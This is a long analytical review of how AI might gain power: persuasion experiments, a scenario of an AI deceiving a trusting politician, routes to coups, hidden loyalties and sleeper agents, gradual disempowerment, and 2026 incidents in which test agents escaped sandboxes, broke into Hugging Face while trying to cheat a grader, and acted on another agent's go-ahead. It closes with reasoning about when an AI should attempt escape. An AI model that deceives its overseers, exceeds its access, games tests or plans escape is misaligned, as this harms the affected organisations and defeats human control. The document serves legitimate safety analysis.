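*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI can change what people do as well as what they say in surveys. In two experiments with a total of 14,779 British adults, models including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6 asked people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. Signing took more effort than moving a slider on a survey, because it required a name and an email address on a separate website. Conversations took about seven minutes. Compared with a neutral conversation, persuasion raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other.

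The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Of the eight strategies compared in the second experiment, giving information about the issue was among the best for changing opinions but had the smallest effect on signatures, at 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that could draw on all the others, including asking for small commitments first and helping people plan when to act, had an effect on signatures of 23.7 percentage points.

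One reason is that the two effects occur in different people. Opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. Supporters need a push at the right moment to act, and giving them more facts adds little. An experiment that measures only opinions would miss the effect on action, which may matter more for political power.

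In the last part of the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children for seven years. Afterwards, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21 pence and the canvassers by 7 pence. The AI used concrete facts about what a donation achieves, so information can help when it is directly relevant to the action.

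These effects mostly faded. When the researchers offered participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much they gave. Five to ten months after the political conversations, opinions had also mostly returned to where they started. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The remaining 1.9 points is still more than the early fading would predict. If opinions had kept fading as fast as they did in the first month of the 2025 experiment, less than a thousandth of the effect would have survived ten months.

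Signing a petition and giving away part of a bonus also require very little sacrifice. Someone who helps an AI seize power might lose their job or go to prison, and none of these experiments involved risks nearly that serious.

### Moving many people slightly

Small effects can matter in a close contest. Suppose 10 million people vote and one side trails by 100,000 votes. Each person who switches sides changes the margin by two votes, so the trailing side needs just over 50,000 switches. If one conversation in 50 produces a switch, that takes about 2.5 million conversations. At six minutes each, they would keep 125 full-time canvassers busy for a year, while an AI could hold all of them in a day.

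A wealthy campaign could afford 125 canvassers, but it would have more trouble getting 2.5 million undecided people to discuss politics for six minutes. The experiments paid their participants, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that exposure, rather than the choice of technique, is the main limit on persuading people to act. An AI that already talks to hundreds of millions of users doesn't have this problem. Its advantage over a rival then comes from its market position, which it could use even if its arguments were only competent.

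Opposing campaigns can use AI too, and their effects may cancel out. But if both sides rent the same few models, the companies that supply them can decide which positions the models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this would give the suppliers influence even if everyone had equal access. A misaligned model that many campaigns used might gain the same kind of influence, as long as nobody noticed it arguing harder for one side.

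### Winning one person to a costly act

An AI trying to get a secret copied or a safeguard switched off has to persuade someone who has a lot to lose. The comparison with the child and the toy is strongest here. Typing fast helps little, because the AI has to work out what this person wants and may have to spend months building a relationship with them.

An AI can make up for some of that skill by approaching many people, if many could do the job. Suppose each person it approaches has a 1 percent chance of agreeing. After 300 approaches, the chance that at least one has agreed is 95 percent. But people who refuse may report the attempt. If each person approached has a 5 percent chance of reporting it, the AI has only a one-in-six chance of finding a helper before somebody does. If the chance of a report is 0.1 percent, the AI's chance of success rises to about 91 percent. Scale therefore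 helps most when the request looks innocent, like the order to mix some chemicals in Bostrom's scenario, and least when any employee would recognise it as a crime.

Often only a few people have the right access, so the AI cannot keep trying. Superhuman social skill would matter most in such cases. The experiments give almost no evidence of whether AI has it, because the participants had no strong reason to refuse.

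### Trust earned by good advice

An AI may not need to persuade someone who already trusts it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* argues that it is a mistake to imagine AI persuasion as a salesman's pitch. In its main example, an AI wants a busy politician to believe that a longtime adviser is disloyal. The AI says so directly, in its usual helpful tone. Over the next month, a think tank publishes a critical report that the AI fabricated, and the politician receives angry voter emails, some of them synthetic. When the politician asks for the evidence on the other side, the AI supplies the weakest arguments it can find.

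The politician has good reason to listen. On an earlier occasion the AI warned about an infrastructure bill, the politician ignored it, and the state spent $40 million on emergency repairs. The argument has four steps:

1. A capable AI gives good advice for a long time, so people who follow it do better than people who don't.
2. Checking everything takes time, and politicians who insist on it fall behind rivals who trust their AI.
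3. The AI also summarises the news and drafts the staff's papers, so sources that seem independent lead back to it.
4. When the AI finally lies, the lie looks the same as the many surprising things it said that were true.

Little of this requires rhetorical talent. Such an AI could get people to accept things slightly outside what they would normally consider, and a series of such decisions might be enough. The essay does not claim that it could convince people of anything, such as that 1 + 1 = 3. Rival AIs could expose the lie, but they might not be in a position to see it, and a politician who sees two trusted AI advisers contradict each other may attribute it to the mistakes that AI sometimes makes.

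People are likely to be too quick to infer that an AI is honest from its record of correct claims. Suppose a politician thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the AI is a schemer, which will tell the truth until it has a lot to gain by lying. The AI then makes 200 claims, all correct. An honest adviser with the same knowledge would have made the same claims, so the chance that the AI is a schemer is still 10 percent. The record is evidence that the AI is competent, but it is evidence of honesty only if the AI had something to gain by lying when it made some of those claims.

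A commenter on the essay replies that human technical advisers are already in this position. They know more than the politicians they serve, and many have an agenda, for instance by exaggerating threats in their own field. They have considerable influence but do not rule, and politicians' trust in them has not been fatal to democracy. The commenter expects AI advisers to be much the same, unless events become so confusing that leaders can no longer follow the arguments even with advisers on both sides. AI developers would also be unlikely to let their models say whatever they liked about the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned.

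The essay answers that a human adviser reaches only a few decision-makers, who still do most of the thinking about whether to believe the advice, while one AI could advise thousands of officials at once and also control much of what they read. The difference is real, but it depends on how governments set up their systems. If ministers use several models from different companies and keep staff who read the original documents, an AI adviser's position is much closer to a human's.

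The essay discusses AI that outperforms people at every task a remote worker can do. People would have reason to trust an uneven system on fewer subjects. A politician who has seen it correctly predict which bridges will fail has reason to believe it about bridges, but not about a colleague's loyalty. Trust sometimes carries over from one subject to another, as it does with famous scientists who comment on politics, and an AI could encourage this. But a system with ordinary political judgement would give ordinary political advice, and leaders would notice when that advice turned out badly.

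The commenter adds that the danger is the temptation to defer to a very competent adviser on every question of strategy, and that "persuasion" is the wrong word for this. On that view, tests of how well a model argues with strangers are a poor measure of the most serious risk, which depends more on how good the model's advice is and on whether the people it advises could still manage without it.

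## Gaining control of institutions

An AI can win a minister's trust with years of good advice and still not control the ministry. Controlling an institution means deciding what it does even when people inside or outside it object. That usually takes some combination of five things:

- formal authority, meaning the legal right to decide
- information about what is going on, and influence over what others know
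- people (or machines) that carry out orders
- money
- force, for when others refuse to comply

Few institutions have all five. A central bank has legal authority and money but no soldiers, and a military junta starts with force but no legal right to rule. The three imaginary systems described at the beginning could each supply different parts themselves. In the table, the gapped system's weakness is planning.

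| Part of control | Uniform system | Uneven system | Gapped system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Needs a person or company to hold it, but could probably win one over | Needs a willing person or company | Needs a willing person or company |
| Information | Collects and interprets it | Collects it by hacking, and judges people's motives as well as a professional would | Collects it, but may not see what matters for the future |
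| Carrying out orders | Replaces office staff, and physical workers if it has robots | Replaces most office staff without outdoing the best of them | Needs people wherever the work involves planning |
| Money | Earns or steals it | Earns it from software or steals it | Earns or steals it, but may need people to decide how to use it |
| Force | Designs weapons and directs robots once somebody has built them | Hijacks weapons that run on software, or needs soldiers | Hijacks weapons, but needs people to plan how to use them |

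Even the uniform system needs human help at first, because people and organisations hold legal authority and own the factories and weapons. It could get that help more easily than the other two systems.

### Replacing people who can refuse

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes three ways governments depend on their citizens. Citizens pay most of the taxes, which gives a government a reason to keep them educated and productive. They serve in the police and the army, where they can refuse an order or stand aside while somebody overthrows the government. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces. Citizens also write, interpret and enforce the laws, using their own judgement.

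Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) examines how one person or a small group could use AI to escape this dependence. One mechanism is singular loyalty, in which AI systems replace soldiers or civil servants and obey a single leader. In one scenario, a military facing a rival power hurries to buy robots that follow both the law and the head of state. Nobody has specified which takes priority when the two conflict, so the robots obey some illegal orders. After a coup, the new ruler could replace even loyal supporters with AI.

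Singular loyalty seems to require AI with a high floor, meaning that it is competent even at its weakest tasks. A soldier's job includes driving, making repairs, guarding prisoners and judging whether a stranger is a threat. If AI can't do one of these things, a person still has to do it. Forethought assumes AI that surpasses top experts in the fields that matter for seizing power and can control robots that fully replace soldiers and manual workers. It cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. It also acknowledges that robots still need significant technical progress to match people at all tasks.

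Suppose a plan fails if any one of 100 indispensable people refuses, and each has a 10 percent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. If AI replaces 90 of them, the chance rises to 35 percent, and if it replaces 99, the chance rises to 90 percent. Replacing the next nine therefore adds more than replacing the first 90, but those nine probably do whatever AI is worst at. They may also refuse together. For instance, if AI can't repair machinery, all the repair technicians keep their jobs and can go on strike.

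A leader can also get obedience without replacing everybody. If surveillance cuts each person's chance of refusing from 10 percent to 1 percent, the chance that none of the 100 refuses is 37 percent, about the same as after replacing 90 of them. An AI that excelled at analysing messages and camera footage might achieve this even if it lacked many other abilities.

A coup also takes far fewer people than running a government. Forethought points out that a few battalions have been enough in the past when they could keep other forces from intervening. Robots need a narrower range of skills to hold a few buildings in a capital for several days than to replace an army. The claim that AI needs a high minimum level of skill across tasks to replace staff is therefore more convincing for running a country than for seizing it.

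Another objection is that staff do more than obey orders. The political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi make this case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026). They quote Dean Ball, the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, who predicted that managers would say "jump" and up to millions of agents would answer "how high?" Farrell and Shalizi reply that officials constantly have to choose between goals with no common measure. During the Second World War, for example, the US War Production Board had to weigh military needs against civilian ones, and no formula could settle the question.

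Officials at every level make such choices, and they adjust to one another without waiting for orders from the top. An official who meets an unusual case can use it to refine their understanding of a rule, whereas an automated system applies what it has already learned, sometimes with misplaced confidence. Farrell and Shalizi doubt that current models or their near-term successors will be systematically better than groups of people at making these trade-offs reliably.

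This is a good reason to expect an automated state to govern badly, but a badly run state can survive. In one of Farrell and Shalizi's examples, provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated their harvests, the central authorities took the crops, and more than 30 million people starved, yet the Communist Party stayed in power. Someone who only wants to keep control can tolerate mistakes that a good administrator would not.

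Farrell and Shalizi also cite research suggesting that AI surveillance may fail to predict who will rebel, because repressive states suppress the open dissent that a model would need as training data. The drop in refusals from 10 percent to 1 percent may therefore be hard to achieve.

### A few strengths in human hands

A group that already has some power needs less from AI. Carlsmith's definition of a dangerous system requires the AI itself to plan and to understand the consequences of gaining power, but people can do both. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, chose the target, gathered the intelligence and planned the attack themselves. A much more capable AI could supply the hacking or weapons research for a plan that people had made. The people and the AI would then have strategic agency together.

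To follow route *k* to power alone, a system needs *a*ᵢ ≥ *t*ᵢₖ for every ability *i* the route requires, where *a*ᵢ is the system's level of that ability and *t*ᵢₖ is the level required. If it works with people whose level is *h*ᵢ, and each task can go to whichever of them is better at it, the condition becomes max(*a*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ) ≥ *t*ᵢₖ. Suppose a route requires a score of 5 for hacking and 2 for strategy. An AI with scores of 8 and 0 cannot follow it alone, and neither can a faction with scores of 1 and 3. Together they can, because their combined scores are 8 and 3.

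Relying on human planners has drawbacks. If each AI agent needs a one-minute decision from a person every hour, that person can direct only 60 agents. The members of the group also have to communicate and move money, which leaves traces, and any of them might back out or report the others.

Forethought describes how such a group could gain control if it had exclusive access to AI much better than anyone else's at weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion or hacking. The group might be a few executives at an AI company or a few government officials. It could secretly develop new weapons, or hack into autonomous weapons that the military already uses. It could also attempt a more traditional coup, using AI to help plan the coup, write propaganda and find legal weaknesses in the constitution.

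Exclusive access is the route that depends least on the AI being superior in every field. Forethought assumes that the AI surpasses experts in all the critical fields, but a group that includes experienced politicians and officers might need it only for hacking. However, hijacked robots would still have to do the work of soldiers, so hacking them helps only if somebody else has already built robots that are good enough at every part of that work.

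Forethought's remaining mechanism is hidden loyalty, in which an AI appears to serve its users or the public but secretly works for one person. A chief executive who has replaced the company's researchers with obedient AI could order it to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to them. That generation could do the same to its successors, until secretly loyal systems were operating the military's weapons.

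80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* cites an Anthropic experiment that suggests hidden loyalties may be possible. Researchers trained "sleeper agents", models that behaved normally until a secret trigger made them hostile, and the triggers could survive standard safety training. Forethought judged in April 2025 that such deception was still basic and easy to discover. It expects better AI to make hidden loyalties easier to create and potentially much harder to find, though detection methods will improve too.

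Giving an AI model a hidden loyalty requires great skill at AI research and perhaps little else. Using that loyalty to seize power requires a wider range of skills, because an institution will give a model important work only if the model does that work well. A secretly loyal model that maintains a ministry's software could leak documents or disable accounts, but it couldn't take over the army by itself unless it was running much of the army.

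The people involved could also be wrong about whom the AI serves. Forethought warns that a coup might succeed with the help of AI that only pretended to be loyal and later seized power itself. The human faction would then have supplied the legal authority, the soldiers and perhaps the strategy that an uneven AI lacked.

### Handing over decisions because it pays

People may give AI control without anyone plotting it. Sotala argues that companies will let AI make more decisions because it cuts costs and improves results, and that competitors will then have to follow. Start-ups may go first, because established companies have a lot to lose if the AI malfunctions. Even after Knight Capital lost $440 million in 2012 because of a fault in its trading software, companies still trusted algorithms with enormous sums.

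Sotala describes a similar trend in the military. Operators once had to order each potentially lethal action, but the US military has sought to have them supervise instead and step in only if something goes wrong. Some missile defense systems gave operators only seconds to accept or override the computer's plan, which may be too little time for a meaningful decision.

This route requires less capability from each AI system than any other route does. A system only has to make one kind of decision better or more cheaply than the person who makes it now, and different systems can take over different decisions. In a scenario that Sotala calls "the gradual takeover", the systems are narrow at first, and some become general through upgrades. Eventually the systems make all the decisions. People know that this is risky, but they depend on the systems and profit from them.

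Kulveit and colleagues extend this reasoning to all of society, arguing that economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well partly because they need people's work. In the United States, labour's share of national income has stayed at around 60 percent for more than a century, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. If AI does most of the work, wages shrink, and so does people's influence as workers, customers and taxpayers. States that live on oil revenue are a partial precedent, since governments that don't rely on taxes can be less responsive to their citizens.

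The effects could reinforce one another. Companies that profit from replacing people could use the money to influence politics and public opinion, which would make it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live comfortably but have less and less say over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. Neither outcome requires AI systems to seek power or coordinate with one another.

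The argument depends more on the breadth of AI's abilities than on their peak level. Kulveit and colleagues expect machines to become more competitive than people in almost all social roles. A collection of uneven systems could achieve this without any one of them being superior at everything, provided that together they had few gaps. Their work might only need to be competent and very low in price.

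A lasting capability gap shared by all AI systems would weaken the argument, since people would still be needed for the work in that gap. If nearly every company needed that work, its value could rise as everything else became cheap. The number of people who benefit would depend on how many the work employs. For example, repair and care jobs for 30 percent of the workforce would preserve much more human influence than specialist jobs for 2 percent.

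Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society that slides into catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The feedback loops in their account only make matters worse, whereas real societies also react against changes they dislike. Jedlička adds that people act on what they expect. Customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money, and the expectation of very powerful AI could similarly set off major social conflict before such AI exists.

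The objection makes a smooth and unopposed decline less plausible. Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and coordinate to stop the process, but they think economic pressure would spread into politics and culture and make resistance hard. A strike works only while employers need the strikers, so resistance is likely to be most effective early, while AI still has gaps that many people are paid to fill.

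### Ruling through advice

An AI that only gives advice could end up in charge without any formal transfer of power. In a scenario described by Sotala, people officially make every decision but lack the time, ability or confidence to check what the AI recommends. Once the AI has a good record, they start to follow its recommendations automatically. Sotala imagines a company whose AI adviser has never been wrong, so nobody wants to risk their job by going against its advice.

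Officials defer to an AI partly because its good advice has earned their trust, but fear of blame can make them defer with much less trust. Suppose an official disagrees with an AI's recommendation. An official who overrules the AI gains a little credit, worth 1, if right, and loses their job, worth 10, if wrong. Following the AI carries no penalty, because nobody blames staff for trusting it. If the official's chance of being right is *p*, overruling the AI is worth *p* − 10(1 − *p*). This is positive only when *p* is more than 10/11, or about 91 percent, so an official who is 80 percent sure that the AI is wrong will still follow it.

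If the official would also lose their job for following bad advice, the threshold would drop to about 48 percent. Much of the AI's power in this example comes from the institution's rules about blame. The AI needs a good enough reputation for those rules to arise, but its abilities can be limited to the subject it advises on.

The AI would need broader abilities to turn this influence into lasting control. In another of Sotala's scenarios, Google follows an AI adviser's strategy, grows more powerful and takes increasingly questionable steps. The AI also writes code that people find hard to understand, and this code sabotages competing AI projects until Google dominates the world. That AI must excel at both strategy and programming. The uneven system could write the code, but its strategic advice would be no better than a good consultant's, so Google would have less reason to depend on it.

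Democracies already delegate important decisions to unelected experts, such as central bankers and constitutional judges. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, explains that this works because legislatures or voters can monitor the experts, assess their performance and take the power back. All three become difficult if an AI understands its overseers far better than they understand it. Several safeguards could then fail at once, because they all rely on the same ability to oversee the AI. Rost also stresses that superior knowledge does not give anyone the right to rule.

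Rost's analysis concerns a superintelligence that is generally far more capable than people. Ministers could still judge the uneven system's political advice, but they would struggle to check its technical advice. That would matter most when a technical choice also affected who held power. For example, a recommendation about how to secure a ministry's network might determine who could switch off the AI.

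### Authority delegated in 2025 and 2026

Albania has gone furthest in giving an AI a formal title. In 2025 its government made a virtual assistant called Diella a minister responsible for public procurement. In November 2026, Kalemi reported in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* that Diella had presented a new, centralised procurement model.

The government describes what Diella is supposed to do in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Prime Minister Edi Rama said it would oversee how technical specifications are set, spending limits calculated and bids evaluated. It would also assemble a file on each business from more than 40 public registers, so companies would no longer have to collect the documents themselves. But people would still make the decisions, and the government was only then ready to start building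 the new electronic system. The agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike* reports that the economy minister aimed to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

Diella therefore had the title of minister long before it had a minister's powers. In *Albanie : l'arnaque Diella, une IA pour cacher la corruption*, Sula (2026) alleges that Diella was used to hide an embezzlement scheme. If so, people held the real authority and used the AI's apparent authority to conceal it.

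In the United States, DOGE, a project led by Elon Musk to cut back the federal administration, gave language models and AI agents various open-ended tasks. Farrell and Shalizi say the results were often very bad. One of the two asked a person close to DOGE whether firing large numbers of experts would endanger national security. The person replied that it would not matter, because artificial general intelligence would arrive in 2026 and the government would then have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway. Officials who stop using a model, which they can do in a day, may still need years to rebuild a team of experts.

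Farrell and Shalizi also report that the Pentagon's undersecretary for research and engineering wants employees to have AI agents check proposed actions against the national defence strategy. The checks would be only advisory, but they could become more than that if superiors started to expect an explanation whenever someone ignored them.

The examples from companies that appeared earlier involve smaller delegations. The table compares them with the government cases.

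| Organisation | What it delegated or planned to delegate | Who could reverse the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Albanian government | A minister's title and planned oversight of procurement | The prime minister, with officials still making the decisions |
| DOGE | Open-ended administrative tasks | The officials in charge, though dismissed experts are hard to replace |
| Pentagon | Checking proposed actions against strategy | Staff and their superiors |
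| Anthropic | Running a small shop | The company's staff |
| OpenAI | Well-defined research tasks lasting a few days | Researchers, who still set the priorities |

None of these organisations gave an AI authority that people could not take back. The DOGE case came closest to a lasting change, but that was because staff left, not because of anything the AI did.

### Slow organisations, law and rivals

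This record fits the view that authority moves to AI much more slowly than AI's abilities improve. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast it transforms society. In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor called AI "normal" in the same sense as electricity and the internet, which also had enormous effects.

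Even if AI speeds up drug discovery, for example, clinical trials will still take years under present rules. Kapoor and colleagues think institutions can and should change such procedures where this would bring benefits. They see institutions as an important source of stability that also needs serious reform. They also found that leading AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research, since expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers the agents produced.

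Before an organisation lets AI approve payments or command staff, it has to change its procedures, decide who is liable for mistakes and often get permission from a regulator. An AI that was brilliant at mathematics would still have to wait for these steps, and many of them involve people who could lose influence and so have good reason to object.

Law and consent also protect institutions. Someone who breaks into a ministry's computers can send orders, but staff who recognise the orders as illegitimate can ignore them. Banks can freeze accounts, and courts can cancel contracts. Soldiers have little reason to join a coup they expect to fail. Forethought explains that coups are rare in mature democracies because soldiers stay loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to do the same.

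Power is also spread across many institutions, so an AI or a human faction that seized one government would still face the rest of the world. Hadshar notes in *Extreme power concentration* that no country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, no company earns even 1 percent, and no single institution makes all the important decisions.

Other governments and companies also have AI, and because current systems are uneven, it is harder for anyone to lead in everything. On GDPx, the benchmark of difficult professional tasks, models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each led in different fields. A group that used the best model for hacking might face defenders who have similar hacking tools and a better model for chip design or biology.

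Forethought agrees that widespread access to powerful AI would help people keep one another in check, but expects access to become more concentrated. Training costs are rising, a company that automates AI research could pull ahead, and governments might merge projects for security reasons. Companies also use models internally for months before releasing them, so comparisons of public models may not show who is ahead. Hadshar lists developments that could instead spread access more widely, such as more companies reaching the frontier, commercial competition continuing to give the public better models, or a sudden acceleration in AI research stalling and letting others catch up.

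The argument that change will be slow is strong against any route that requires organisations to adopt AI, whether to replace staff, make decisions or give advice, because slow adoption gives people time to notice problems and reverse course. The argument is weaker against gradual disempowerment, which could still happen over decades. The protection that law and consent provide also depends partly on people who can refuse orders, so it weakens as AI replaces them.

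Slow adoption gives less protection against a small group with exclusive access to powerful AI. Such a group can develop weapons or break into computers without waiting for anyone else to reorganise. But a plan to hijack military robots depends on how many the military has deployed. Armies may be slow to buy them in peacetime, but Forethought warns that war or the threat of war could lead to rushed deployment with fewer safeguards.

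## Warning signs, human oversight and deliberately limited abilities

The slow spread of AI through organisations gives people time to reverse course, but only if they notice that something is wrong. Morris and colleagues give one reason why an uneven profile might make AI more dangerous and another why it might make AI safer. They leave the question of how unevenness relates to real-world risk to future research.

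### Poor judgement and dependence on people

The case against unevenness is what Morris and colleagues call the "Golem Problem". The golem of Jewish legend is a clay figure that carries out orders literally. A system with superhuman skill in coding or science but little common sense might likewise pursue a narrow objective without anticipating the consequences. The argument has three premises:

- The system is good enough at something to do serious harm.
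- It does not recognise when an action is harmful or goes beyond what its users wanted.
- It acts freely enough that nobody stops it in time.

The case for unevenness is that a specialist cannot carry out a complex plan across several domains by itself. It continues to need people to fill its gaps, and those people would probably also watch what it does. Morris and colleagues therefore think that such a system arguably poses a lower risk of escaping human control than a smooth one. This argument needs four premises:

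- Escaping human control takes a plan that draws on several abilities.
- The system's gaps are in abilities that the plan requires.
- Only people can fill those gaps.
- The people who fill them understand what they are helping with and would refuse if it were dangerous.

AI systems may not always depend on people to fill gaps in their abilities, because tools and other AI systems can fill them too. People may also be poor overseers. Morris and colleagues warn that users who see what a system does best may overestimate how well it does its weakest tasks and trust it too much.

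The two arguments conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different harms and different gaps in ability. A weak grasp of context makes accidents more likely, while weak planning makes it harder to seize lasting control. A system with both gaps could be both more accident-prone and less able to take over than a uniform system.

Researchers could test the Golem argument by comparing models that are equally good at hacking but differ in their grasp of context, and counting how often each goes beyond its task. To test the dependence argument, they could put a model in a simulated takeover and help it with one ability at a time, for instance by giving it a plan written by a human expert. A jump in its success rate would mean that weak planning had been holding it back, while little change would mean that this weakness had offered little protection.

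### Agents that left their test environments

Several tests that went wrong in 2026 provide some evidence. In July, during internal tests of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents got around the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They could also read 956 secrets, such as credentials, stored in OpenAI's systems.

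The agents were trying to cheat on the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident were among those 198. Most agents had already obtained the answer they needed, but they wrongly believed that the grading program also checked how they had found it, so they went on for days without improving their scores. This resembles the Golem Problem because the agents combined great technical skill with a narrow objective and poor judgement about what was worth doing.

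Some agents knew they were overstepping. One called the attack on Hugging Face "arguably unauthorized" in its reasoning, then returned to solving the task. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems, but continued after a fellow agent with no authority over it posted a go-ahead and a six-minute deadline. Other agents refused to take part. Better foresight alone might not have prevented the incident, because some agents foresaw the problem and carried on. OpenAI also found that earlier training had sometimes rewarded similar behaviour.

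The incident weakens the premise that only people can make up for the abilities an AI lacks. The agents were supposed to work separately, but without human help they improvised a message board, divided up the work and shared what they found. They also got in one another's way, and their heavy activity caused an outage that led to a security investigation. A careful planner would have avoided that. One agent suggested emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another rejected the idea, so the incident does not show whether they could have persuaded anyone. Their hacking skill was enough to get them into another company's systems, but nothing in the incident suggests that it would have been enough to keep control of those systems.

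Other developers reported similar cases:

- Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Claude models that entered the real systems of three organisations during tests. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, as Anthropic explains in a later assessment.
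- The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access in another test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says that the model then took a series of unauthorised actions online.
- Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got out of a test environment in the UK and reached the internet. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) records no direct harm.

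In the first of Anthropic's cases, the people who set up the test were partly responsible for the models' poor grasp of context. A model that attacks a real company may wrongly think the company is simulated, and common sense helps only if a system can tell which situation it is in.

The OpenAI and Anthropic models were both running without some of the safeguards that protect the public versions. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to break into infrastructure during the same kind of test. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incidents are therefore better evidence of what such models can do than of how they normally behave.

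### Which profile gives more warning

If a system's abilities all rise together, people can learn a lot about the others by testing one, and they can extrapolate the trend. With an uneven system, they have to test each ability separately. Morris and colleagues point out that anyone who tracks only a system's weakest abilities could miss a sudden jump in a stronger one. A leap in the ability to find software flaws, for example, could put power grids and banks at risk before their defences were ready.

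Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is K3 with much more training, shows how quickly a single ability can improve. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that K3 solved 33.3 percent of the tasks on the company's test of exploiting real software flaws, while a version of K3.1 Pro trained without special precautions solved 90.5 percent. The score on a test of long coding projects rose only from 55.95 to 61.2 percent, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. Points on the two tests aren't equivalent, but someone who watched only the coding score would have had little reason to expect such a change in hacking.

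The floor, meaning the level of a system's weakest abilities, is still worth watching. Morris and colleagues argue that a higher floor makes new peaks more likely, and that complex attacks need reasoning, coding and specialist knowledge together. They also doubt that a system with a very low floor would affect society much, however good it was at mathematics, because it would probably lack the memory or planning to use its strengths.

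Uniform progress makes abilities easier to predict, but its effects could be more sudden. If a route to power requires level 3 in four abilities, a uniform system that rises from 2.5 to 3.5 in a year reaches the required level in all four that year. An uneven system might reach level 3 in hacking several years before it reaches level 3 in planning. In the meantime, people could see it misuse that skill and improve their defences. Morris and colleagues suspect that jobs will follow a similar pattern. Employers may replace few people with a uniform AI until it becomes cheaper than human workers, and then replace many at once.

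A system that is excellent at strategy might also hide its abilities during tests. OpenAI's agents hid little, since they wrote about their plans in their reasoning. The company estimates that its current system for monitoring reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Unevenness may also slow progress. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, Toner says that lasting unevenness would make it less likely that an automated researcher achieves ten years of progress in six months. Governments would then have more time to experiment and adapt. However, METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed even though AI is still uneven, which is some evidence against such a slowdown.

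Even a clear warning sign is useless if nobody acts on it. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on May 12. An internal team noticed the messages in late May, but the people who later handled the security problem did not know how significant they were. On June 27 a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and the staff on duty decided the test could continue. The agents entered Hugging Face about two weeks later, and OpenAI did not begin to stop the tests until July 19.

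Anthropic took longer than OpenAI to notice its incidents. Chang (2026), in *Anthropic discloses AI testing breach days after OpenAI incident*, reports that the company found three incidents, all since April, by reviewing 141,006 test sessions after OpenAI's disclosure. Muncaster (2026), in *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident*, reports that Anthropic announced a fourth in September. At both companies, the evidence existed for weeks or months before anyone understood it.

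### Acting early with poor odds

Sotala points out that an AI might try to escape human control despite poor odds, because a rival could act first. It might also have a more modest aim than world domination, such as gaining enough freedom to protect itself from stronger AIs. In a scenario Sotala calls "the wars of the desperate AIs", many organisations build misaligned prototypes with limited abilities. Each prototype expects that another may be stronger, so several attack even though they will probably fail, and they do catastrophic damage before people contain them.

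Suppose an AI has a chance *p* of success if it acts now and *q* if it acts in a month, and a chance *r* of losing its opportunity in the meantime. Waiting is better only if (1 − *r*)*q* > *p*. If a month of preparation would raise the chance of success from 10 to 12 percent, acting now is better whenever *r* is greater than 1 − 10/12, or one in six.

An uneven AI could have less to gain from waiting than a uniform one. If its weak ability is not improving, *q* is about equal to *p*, and even a small risk of losing the opportunity favours acting now. The risk may not be small, because developers often replace a model within months and the new model may have different goals.

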